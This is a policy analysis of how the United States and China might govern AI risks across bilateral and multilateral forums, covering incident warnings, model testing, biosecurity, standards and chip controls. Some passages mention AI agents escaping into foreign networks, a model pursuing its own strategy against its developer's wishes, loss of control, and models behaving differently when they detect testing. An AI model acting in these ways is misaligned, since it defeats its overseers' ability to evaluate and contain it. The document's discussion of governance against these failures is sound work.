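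On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They had not yet agreed on the inspections article, so they left it blank and filled it in five months later. Other countries then demanded changes, and obtained stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology, a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty took effect in March 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and about 190 states now belong.

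Other countries wanted a nuclear non-proliferation agreement before the two superpowers drafted one. Ireland first raised the idea in 1958, and the UN General Assembly backed it unanimously in 1961, but there was still no text that both Washington and Moscow would accept. They produced one during the Vietnam War, when relations between them were cool.

China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower plot and did not join until 1992, after it had held nuclear weapons for 28 years. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. So the treaty was least effective at restraining the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons. Other governments that might build frontier models could likewise refuse to join a US-China agreement on AI, or withdraw from it later.

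Another superpower agreement never spread. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. In 2007, the United States and Russia invited all other countries to give up these missiles, and none joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had offered other countries nuclear technology and some reassurance about their neighbours, but the missile proposal asked countries such as China and Iran to give up useful weapons for almost nothing in return. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of cheating.

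### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, Beijing stopped eight kinds of contact with Washington. It cancelled calls between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

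The maritime agreement, signed in 1998, provides for regular meetings between American and Chinese officers about dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The officers go over recent cases, such as a fighter jet flying too close to a patrol plane, and discuss how to avoid collisions. The agreement set no detailed rules of conduct, but the two militaries added some in non-binding documents in 2014 and 2015.

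These talks would have been useful during the suspension. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole previous decade. Some came before the suspension began in August 2022, so it did not cause all of them. But the officers whose job was to discuss such incidents did not meet again until April 2024, in Hawaii, 20 months after Beijing cancelled the meetings.

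Most of the other contacts also resumed. Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks at the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022. Their climate envoys had already been speaking informally at that month's UN conference in Egypt. The multilateral conference gave the two sides a place to meet while their own channel was closed, which is one of the better practical arguments for keeping both multilateral and bilateral talks.

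Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022 because of a visit to Taiwan, even though climate should have been one of the safer subjects. Stern had deliberately presented it to the Chinese as a "positive pillar" in a relationship full of conflict, and Xi had said something similar in Paris in 2015. Beijing would be just as tempted to suspend AI talks, especially if Americans seemed to want them more than the Chinese did.

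Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record in crises. In May 1999, a year after Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin set up a direct line, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk.

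China had reasons for these refusals. A Chinese leader who answers at once may look forgiving while the public is still angry, and Chinese officers suspect that reliable hotlines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. The Belgrade case suggests that calls through the incident channel could also go unanswered. Nobody answered Clinton even though he was calling to admit a mistake, as an American official would be if an AI agent escaped into a Chinese network. A written warning sent to a technical office would at least arrive, even if no minister was willing to talk.

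### What happens when Washington leaves

China is not the only government that walks away. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from a long list of multilateral bodies, including these:

| Body | When the administration announced its withdrawal | When the withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | January 2025 | January 2026 |
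| UNESCO | July 2025 | End of December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | January 2026 | One year after formal notice |

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 organisations and agreements, including the climate convention, the UN's panel of climate scientists and UN Women. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the order by saying the United States seeks cooperation "where it serves our people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump pulls US from UN's 'premier' agreement on climate change* (2026).

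The bodies themselves carried on. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said that all other nations were "stepping forward together". He was presenting a serious loss in the best light, but the Paris Agreement still exists and China remains a party to it. By contrast, the maritime meetings had only two parties, so they stopped when Beijing left in 2022.

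Treaties usually require a country to give notice before it withdraws. A year's notice gives a government time to change its mind, though it may stop cooperating long before it leaves. E&E News' *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty* reports that the United States sent no delegation to the UN climate talks in Brazil in late 2025, when it was still a party to both the 1992 treaty and the Paris Agreement.

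Multilateral forums therefore last longer as institutions, but a particular country's promise to them is no safer. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice. When the United States leaves such an agreement, China's promises to the other parties continue, which may reassure an American official who wants a lasting Chinese commitment. But the United States loses its seat in the meetings where governments review whether China is keeping those promises.

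In 2026, the administration ordered those 66 withdrawals but opened new AI talks with Beijing. This also weakens the assumption that direct channels fail first, since this administration, at least, finds two-party talks easier to maintain than participation in the UN.

### Overlapping institutions and forum shopping

Neither side's preferred forum is likely to govern AI alone. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate governance already works this way, with the UN convention, a scientific panel, the World Bank, the G20, and networks of cities and investors each doing part of the work.

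Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because governments can work on several problems at once, choose different members for each, and start with non-binding promises while a treaty is out of reach. They can also revise the rules as the technology changes. On this view, an overly narrow US-China agreement is less of a problem, because other bodies can take up what it leaves out.

The drawbacks come from having nobody in charge. Two bodies may duplicate each other's work while another problem gets no attention, and governments can more easily avoid blame. Governments can also go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer they want. A government that finds no such body may create one. Klein and Patrick warn that rivals such as the United States and China are especially prone to this.

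Forum shopping can produce a stronger rule. In June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to deal with hydrofluorocarbons, the gases used in air conditioners, through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. These gases warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, so the treaty was a slightly unusual choice. However, it already put binding duties on developing countries after a grace period, which the climate talks had failed to do for years. In October 2016, its members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to a binding schedule for reducing the gases. Other governments had been proposing this since 2009, so the agreement between Obama and Xi was not the only cause, but Chinese support removed a major obstacle.

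Cybersecurity went less well, and Klein and Patrick call it a cautionary tale. A UN expert group agreed on some norms in 2015, but its successor broke down in 2017. The next year the General Assembly set up two groups on nearly the same subject, one proposed by the United States and one by Russia, and diplomats from smaller countries had to follow both. The two groups eventually endorsed the 2015 norms, so the damage was limited, but they had spent years repeating earlier discussions. The ban on commercial theft was not among those norms, so a government that disliked the ban could work on cybersecurity at the UN without having to discuss it.

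The same could easily happen to the definition of an AI incident. If Washington and Beijing agreed on one, the United States might take it to the OECD and China to the new organisation in Shanghai. Dozens of countries would report the same events in the same way if both bodies adopted the text unchanged, but if each edited it, there would soon be two definitions, and a government that wanted to hide an incident could choose the one that didn't cover it. The G20 dropped definitions when it borrowed from the OECD in 2019, which suggests that the risk is real. The two governments could reduce it by agreeing beforehand which words neither would reopen elsewhere.

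### Companies, speed and proof

The older agreements mostly dealt with things that governments owned or controlled directly. Xi could order the army's hackers to stop, and Soviet leaders knew where their warheads were. But private companies build most frontier AI models, and they would not be parties to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, so each government would have to carry out its promises through domestic laws or orders. In the United States, that might mean persuading Congress or relying on presidential orders that a successor could cancel.

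Private security firms helped make the cyber promise credible because, as a second Lawfare article points out, they supplied the evidence of whether China was keeping it. They could do so because a theft leaves traces on the victim's computers. When an AI model deceives its testers or behaves dangerously in a laboratory, the evidence usually stays with the company that built it. An American security firm could find a Chinese AI agent in an American network, but it could not find out about a failed safety test in Hangzhou.

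AI also changes much faster than warheads or power stations. A nuclear explosive is much the same today as in 1968, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never needed to redefine it. A rule that cannot adapt can end up covering only a small part of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol fixed its list of countries with targets in 1997, and within a decade, by Stern's account, it covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

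Many proposed AI treaties would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found starting thresholds that differed by a factor of 10,000. All of these thresholds would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. One proposal calls for governments to review the threshold every year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. On the faster schedule, a suspension as long as the one in the maritime talks would mean missing about ten revisions. An AI agreement needs regular meetings more than the older treaties did, so Beijing's habit of cancelling them is more dangerous.

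Governments also have no agreed way to verify most of the commitments they might make. International inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use. Tests of AI models are much less settled. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Even a perfect test would not reveal an accident that a laboratory had concealed, so the incident channel would still depend on each government's honesty.

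## Which issues suit which forum

In 2013, Obama and Xi took one group of gases, hydrofluorocarbons, to the treaty that suited it without settling which forum should govern the climate as a whole. American officials could likewise choose a forum for each AI issue. A warning about a runaway AI agent may have to reach Beijing within minutes, whereas a product standard can take years and works best if every country uses it, so there is little reason to negotiate both in the same place.

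Beijing already works in several forums at once. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun endorsed both the UN's central role and the new dialogue with Washington in the same answer, Xinhua reported. Trump is more selective. On the day he met Xi, he told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An American official can respect that preference and still ask, for each issue, whether a bilateral agreement is enough.

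### Five tests

Five questions help to match an issue to a forum:

- Whose consent does the rule need in order to work?
- How much of the information behind it must stay secret?
- How fast must it operate?
- Can anyone verify that the parties are complying?
- Can countries or companies outside the agreement undo it?

Talks that need secrecy or speed are easier with few parties, but a rule that outsiders could undo is better negotiated with many. The choice also depends on whose consent is needed. Two governments can run a hotline between themselves, but they cannot police a biological laboratory in a third country without its agreement. Extra signatures add little to a promise that nobody can check. Where inspection is possible, China may prefer inspectors from an international body to Americans.

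The answers often conflict for a single issue. An official can then split it and take the parts to different forums.

### What extra parties cost

With more parties, more governments might refuse. As an illustration only, suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a text and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of parties. The last column repeats the calculation for an easier text, which each government has a 99% chance of accepting.

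| Parties | All accept, if each is 95% likely to | All accept, if each is 99% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the United States and China) | 90% | 98% |
| 21 (the members of the G20) | 34% | 81% |
| 193 (the members of the UN) | 0.005% | 14% |

These figures exaggerate the problem because governments do not decide independently. Members of the EU and the G77 coordinate their positions, and many countries would drop their doubts about a text once Washington and Beijing both supported it. If every government followed the same lead, the chance would stay at 95% however many took part.

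The General Assembly can also vote. If each of its 193 members were 95% likely to vote yes, about 183 would on average, and a majority would be almost certain. In the G20, diplomats can soften a text when someone objects, so having many members more often leads to vague wording than to complete failure.

The illustration also overstates the prospects for direct talks. It assumes a 95% chance that Beijing will accept an American text, which is too high for any promise that would require China to give something up.

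Leaving countries out can also weaken an agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep the weights of their most dangerous models private, a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates might publish a comparable model a year later, so the agreement would have delayed publication by only a year. If they limited the computing power that a company may use to train a model, a company could try to rent chips in a third country that had made no such commitment. The incident channel can do some good with only two members, however, because no third country could undo a warning that Washington had already sent to Beijing.

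### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells audiences at home.

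The researchers took 430 passages from these documents and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers separately graded the overlap on each subject, then settled their disagreements through discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that most of it pointed to different views or priorities.

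| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models; attacking them to find faults; outside audits; licensing or registration; labels on AI-generated content |
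| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues propose that official talks cover the questions closest to national security, such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability and other questions of commercial product safety. For labels on AI-generated content, they suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, work with Chinese companies. They would leave newer ideas, such as registering the largest models, to unofficial talks.

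That division makes sense, but the evidence behind it is uneven. About 85% of the American passages come from executive branch documents, and many of those come from one Biden order on AI that Trump has since cancelled. Nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies. So the study partly compares a former American administration with Chinese businesses. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people would have sorted the passages. They also accept that common ground is not always where talks would do the most good.

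The weak overlaps may be the most useful result. In 2024 the two countries had little in common on disclosing information, which an incident channel depends on, or on controlling computing power, which a limit on frontier models would probably depend on.

### Warnings about AI incidents

Urgent warnings suit a bilateral channel in most respects. They need only a sender and a receiver, they can contain secrets, and they have to be fast. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends limiting the channel to the United States and China because they lead in frontier AI and a small membership keeps other political disputes out. The existing lines are a poor substitute because the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people who answer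 may not understand a technical report.

Washington and Moscow had a similar problem before they set up their hotline in 1963. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987, may be a better model for AI than the hotline. Their staff exchange short messages in a fixed format, day and night, about matters that arms control agreements cover. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) argues that a fixed format would force the American and Chinese governments to decide in advance what they need to know.

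As of 17 November, neither the US nor China had published a threshold for sending a warning or said what should happen after one is sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Karson and Koh would have warnings cover a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude problems that develop slowly. They would also exclude attacks that clearly come from the other government, which officials should handle elsewhere.

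"Large-scale" could still mean many things. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a firmer rule for the worst cases. They borrow it from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. In their scheme, three kinds of AI event would trigger a warning even if nobody had yet been hurt:

- a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
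- someone has taken a model's weights without permission;
- a developer has lost control of a model.

Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier AI requires the theft of a model's weights to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have had the weights for months.

They tested their full scheme, which has eight criteria, on ten cases. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The scheme worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. But an agent that had pursued its own strategy against its developer's wishes qualified only for an alert, and an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, qualified for neither. Because the same team designed the scheme and ran the test,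 the ten results are weak evidence of how officials would apply it under pressure.

The three automatic triggers are the most useful part for Washington and Beijing. Theft would be the hardest to agree on. If someone stole the weights of an American model, officials in Washington would probably suspect Chinese hackers and would be reluctant to tell Beijing how much they knew. The two sides could start with loss of control, which embarrasses the developer without implicating the other government.

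They also have to agree on what to put in a warning. Karson and Koh want factual, technical information and no discussion of blame. Suppose an American AI agent has entered the network of a Chinese power company. The Chinese engineers would need to know when it got in, which systems it has reached, whether the developer can still stop it, how to block it, and whom to call. They would not need the model's weights or a full account of the software flaw it used, which could help them attack someone else.

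The follow-up to a warning matters as much as the warning. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the formal report of an incident from the response to it and from the routine exchange of safety knowledge. The channel announced in September covers only the warning. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, modelled on the maritime talks, in which the two countries would agree on definitions before an incident and review each incident afterwards.

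Regular use would also show whether the line works. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The governments could take the case of the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal and work out, hour by hour, what each would have wanted to be told if the portal had been Chinese. This would reveal few secrets and soon expose any disagreement about thresholds.

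Al-Sayed doubts that any of this will work without stricter domestic regulation. The nuclear centres pass on facts about weapons that governments own, but AI models belong to companies, and some recent break-ins came to light only because a company reported them. Karson and Koh agree that both governments have poor information about their own laboratories, but they would set up the channel anyway because building it will take time. They have the better case on timing, since a channel that carries only what companies choose to report is better than none, as long as neither government takes the other's silence as proof that all is well.

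Membership is also disputed. Health officials and nuclear regulators already warn their counterparts abroad through multilateral agreements, and the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents dates from 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. An AI agent can cross any border, so other countries have a good claim to be warned. But a worldwide system would need a threshold for warnings that nearly 200 governments accept. The sensible compromise is to warn Beijing and any country in immediate danger directly, then send everyone a fuller report in the OECD's common format. That format would also suit slower harms that do not need a hotline, such as the psychological effects of chatbots.

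### Military AI and nuclear command

American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). They proposed placing nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of any cyberattack with serious consequences, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

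Nuclear command suits direct talks because it is so secret and few countries have nuclear weapons. At the Seoul summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a text that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later, Xi affirmed a similar principle with Biden. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, but it found the narrow statement easier to accept from one other government. Russia, Britain and France would be the natural governments to approach next.

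The REAIM summits have since lost support. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, would leave out much of the world's likely use. Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and many others build or use armed drones. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, include most of the countries that matter, but they work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to three to hold further consultations in New York, which showed that concern is widespread among governments but did not oblige any of them to give up a weapon.

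Supporters of the UN route want a binding treaty before autonomous weapons spread further. Kerry and colleagues think no broader agreement is possible until Washington and Beijing agree. China favours a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that it would cover few real ones, and the United States has resisted a new treaty. For now, the two governments could do more good by setting common expectations for how thoroughly each tests a military system before using it, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended after the 2023 summit. They could then bring any shared definition to the UN talks in Geneva. Accidents between drones and ships belong in the existing maritime talks.

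Verification is weak in all of these forums. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike and still not know whether the officer had time to question the computer's advice, and a government could change the software the day after the inspection.

### Exchanging methods for testing models

The allied testing network can develop testing methods first, but China has to be included eventually. Scholefield and colleagues note that testing institutes may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from their own country. They would then have to trust each other's results. China has no single national testing institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

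*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that governments keep some tests classified and that scientists standardise others for open international use. Under that arrangement, the Super Intelligence Dialogue could compare how each side tests whether AI models can help make biological weapons, and a standards body could work on tests of ordinary reliability.

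Some problems are technical enough to discuss without revealing much. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie named two at the Brookings event that China Daily covered: how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and how to build a closed environment that a capable agent cannot escape. Developers in both countries would benefit from solutions, and neither government would have to accept a limit in return.

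The two sides would still have to agree on what a test result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on a model's score but disagree about whether to allow its release.

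### Biological misuse

Biological misuse needs both kinds of forum. Washington and Beijing can ask most leading developers to test their models for it, and the details should stay secret. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries approach the risk differently. American documents dealt with how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A Chinese state research institute tested whether models produced information on hazardous chemicals, and classed such information with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. One 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. Official talks could usefully begin with this difference.

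Testing models will not stop someone who already has a dangerous open model. That person may still need to buy made-to-order DNA, and a supplier anywhere in the world could sell it without checking who the customer is. The United States and China cannot close that gap alone. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has more than 180 members but no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. The offer was unusual for a president who dislikes global rules on AI, and it gives American diplomats a reason to discuss the subject at the UN.

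### Cybercrime and non-state actors

Nikkei reported before the New York talks that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest a working group on keeping models from non-state actors, since documents from both countries stress protecting weights from theft.

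Direct talks are a good place for that exchange, but arrests depend on police in whatever country the criminals use. Governments disagree about which treaty should handle that police cooperation. The United States belongs to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, but China does not. China signed a newer UN convention, adopted by the General Assembly in December 2024, at the opening ceremony in Hanoi the next October. The United States did not sign it there.

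Supporters of the UN cybercrime convention say it reaches countries that never joined the Budapest Convention, the older European treaty. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the UN convention to demand evidence against dissidents. American officials who share that fear can pursue criminals through the Budapest Convention and handle cases involving China in direct talks. They will have more trouble with countries that are outside the Budapest Convention and have no such talks with the United States.

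Cooperation on crime also needs clear limits. Each government uses hacking to spy on the other, and a detailed warning about one hacking group could reveal how American agencies monitor other groups.

### Technical standards

Standards suit a large forum because they gain value as more countries use them, and because companies publish most of the material that has to be agreed on. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control.

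The International Organization for Standardization and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Each country has one national member, and the American member is a private organisation in which companies do much of the work. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it, so neither China nor the United States can block a text alone.

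The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, and the State Department leads the American delegation. Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for standards, which would give governments, many of them friendly to China, more influence over the result. Supporters of the ITU reply that poorer countries take part there more easily than in committees full of engineers from large companies. The joint ISO and IEC committee is the better choice for safety standards because the people who build the systems take part in it. The case for the ITU is stronger on telecommunications networks, which it already handles.

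Both are slow. The researcher Kristina Fort, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, thinks AI safety institutes could write standards faster than the joint committee, although fewer countries might accept them as legitimate. The institutes could draft a method for testing models and then submit it to the committee.

Labels on AI-generated content would make a good early project. China has required them since September 2025, and American companies have their own system. Labels help little if phones and websites in other countries cannot read them, and working on them together would reveal nothing about weapons.

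### Help for developing countries

Training and equipment need the consent of the countries that receive them. They involve few secrets, and anyone can check whether a promised course took place. The UN and APEC are suitable forums for agreeing on needs and publishing what each donor has done. Washington and Beijing both want to keep their own programmes, because they hope to win customers and friends through them.

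Developing countries disagree about how much this competition matters. A government that can play one donor off against the other may get a better offer, but a small country with few officials might prefer a single programme through the UN. The United States could satisfy both by paying for its own projects and reporting them to the UN in a common format. It would also have something to offer when it asks those governments for help with biological security or crime.

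### Limits on frontier development

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would limit advanced AI through a multilateral treaty, usually with a new international organisation to enforce it. Some would start with a bilateral treaty because it looks more achievable in the short term. The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide agency but prioritises American and Chinese participation, then the EU's. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty under which national safety institutes could order a pause in a model's development, and they say the United States and China must both join.

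A treaty between the United States and China could be quicker to negotiate, and only a small number of companies are involved, but it would not cover data centres in third countries. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest bringing those countries in by creating an international body to certify governments that enforce agreed standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both joined, most other governments would find it hard to stay out. Another proposal is a framework convention, which sets broad aims first and adds detailed duties later, as the UN climate convention did.

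Any of these would need verification. Scholefield and colleagues think customs and financial records would be the easiest way to follow large shipments of chips. Satellites could find data centres by their heat, and inspectors could visit them. Devices inside the chips might eventually report how a company uses the chips, but engineers still have to develop these devices. None of these methods would reveal everything, and each would show foreigners something about a country's most valuable industry.

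Lewis thinks arms control is the wrong approach for now because the US and Chinese governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. But Anthropic has called for slower AI progress, and Al-Sayed notes that the heads of other AI companies supported the idea. A government that waited for perfect data might also never negotiate. Still, no forum can produce an agreement while Trump opposes one. Until that changes, unofficial talks are the right place for arms control, and experts could use them to work out how to measure compliance with a limit and carry out inspections.

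### Chip controls

Washington has kept chips out of the AI talks. According to Stanciuc, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the September meeting in New York that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

The five tests support leaving chips out of talks on safety. The United States can restrict American exports without China's consent, but it needs help from the other countries that supply the chip industry, above all the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older international group for export controls, works by consensus and includes Russia, so Washington has relied on direct agreements with a few suppliers. Third countries can undermine the controls by reselling chips or renting them out, so American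 officials have to deal with those governments as well.

Chinese officials can reasonably answer that the restrictions are part of the same contest, and that Washington is asking for openness about Chinese models while trying to slow their development. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported on 20 November that analysts expected the latest chip curbs to test the détente between the two countries. Even if it is wise to keep the restrictions separate from talks about openness, that separation is therefore fragile.

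Incident warnings and model tests can be negotiated separately from chips, but a treaty limiting frontier models would probably have to cover chips too. The most practical ways to verify such limits involve counting and tracking chips, and Beijing would be unlikely to let foreigners count its chips while Washington decided how many it could buy.

### The issues side by side

The table gives the best starting point for each issue and the forum that could take it further.

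| Issue | Start with | Then take it to | Main reason | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent incident warnings | Bilateral channel, plus any country in immediate danger | OECD format for later reports | Speed and secrecy | Whether all countries should receive warnings at once |
| AI in nuclear command | Bilateral channel | Russia, Britain and France | Few countries have the weapons | Whether a promise nobody can check is worth much |
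| Autonomous weapons | UN talks in Geneva, with US-China talks alongside | A treaty, if the main military powers agree | Many countries build them | Whether Washington and Beijing must agree first |
| Methods for testing models | Allied testing network | Bilateral channel; ISO and IEC for open methods | Some tests are dangerous to share | How much to show China |
| Biological misuse | Bilateral channel for tests of models | Biological Weapons Convention | Suppliers and laboratories are everywhere | Whether to treat it as forbidden content or as added ability |
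| Cybercrime and non-state actors | Bilateral channel for threat information | Cybercrime treaties | Criminals can move to third countries | Which treaty to use |
| Technical standards | ISO and IEC | National laws | Wide use makes a standard valuable | Whether the ITU should lead |
| Help for developing countries | UN and APEC | National programmes that report to them | Recipients must agree | Whether donors should compete |
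| Limits on frontier models | Unofficial talks | US-China agreement, then a wider treaty | Verification is immature and outsiders could undo the limits | Whether to seek limits at all, and with how many parties |
| Chip controls | Talks with supplier countries | Countries that host data centres | China's consent is unnecessary | Whether to keep them out of AI talks |

A few changes would shift which forum suits each issue. If a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates built a frontier model, a two-member warning system would miss some of the most serious accidents, and that country would have to join. Better open models would make it less useful to control a handful of companies and more useful to protect DNA suppliers and power grids in every country. A reliable way to inspect data centres would give officials a reason to move discussion of limits on frontier models from unofficial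 talks into official ones.

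## Who speaks on AI in Washington and Beijing

When the United States moves an AI issue to a different forum, the negotiators usually change on both the American and Chinese sides. For example, US economic officials would handle incident warnings in direct talks with China, but diplomats would handle them at the UN and scientists in the allied testing network. The table shows who spoke for each government on AI in 2026.

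| Forum | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| UN | State Department missions, with speakers from the White House science office | Foreign Ministry |
| G20 technology meeting | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director | Jiang Chenghua, a vice commerce minister |
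| OECD | State Department mission in Paris | Nobody, because China is not a member |
| Allied testing network | CAISI | Nobody, because China is not a member |

The State Department runs the American missions to the UN and the OECD, but officials from outside the department have often spoken for the United States on AI. At the Security Council in 2025, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, and a member of his staff spoke at the UN's first AI Dialogue.

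### The American agencies

Bessent leads the AI talks largely because they grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Trump had already put him in charge of. According to Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. Bessent has influence with the president but only a small staff to coordinate with agencies that know far more about AI.

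The Treasury has some recent experience with AI's risks to software security. In May, Lawder reported for Reuters that its officials were working with the 11 largest American banks to fix software flaws that models like Mythos might exploit. But Bessent, who meets the Chinese, does not control chip sales, which they have asked for most often. He said he knew nothing about approvals to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China because the Commerce Department made those decisions.

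Commerce's technical knowledge and legal power are in separate offices. Its testing body, CAISI, knows more than any other American agency about evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI examine their advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. It also has little political protection. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

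Commerce's export control officials have the legal power that CAISI lacks. The June order restricting Claude Fable 5 rested on export law.

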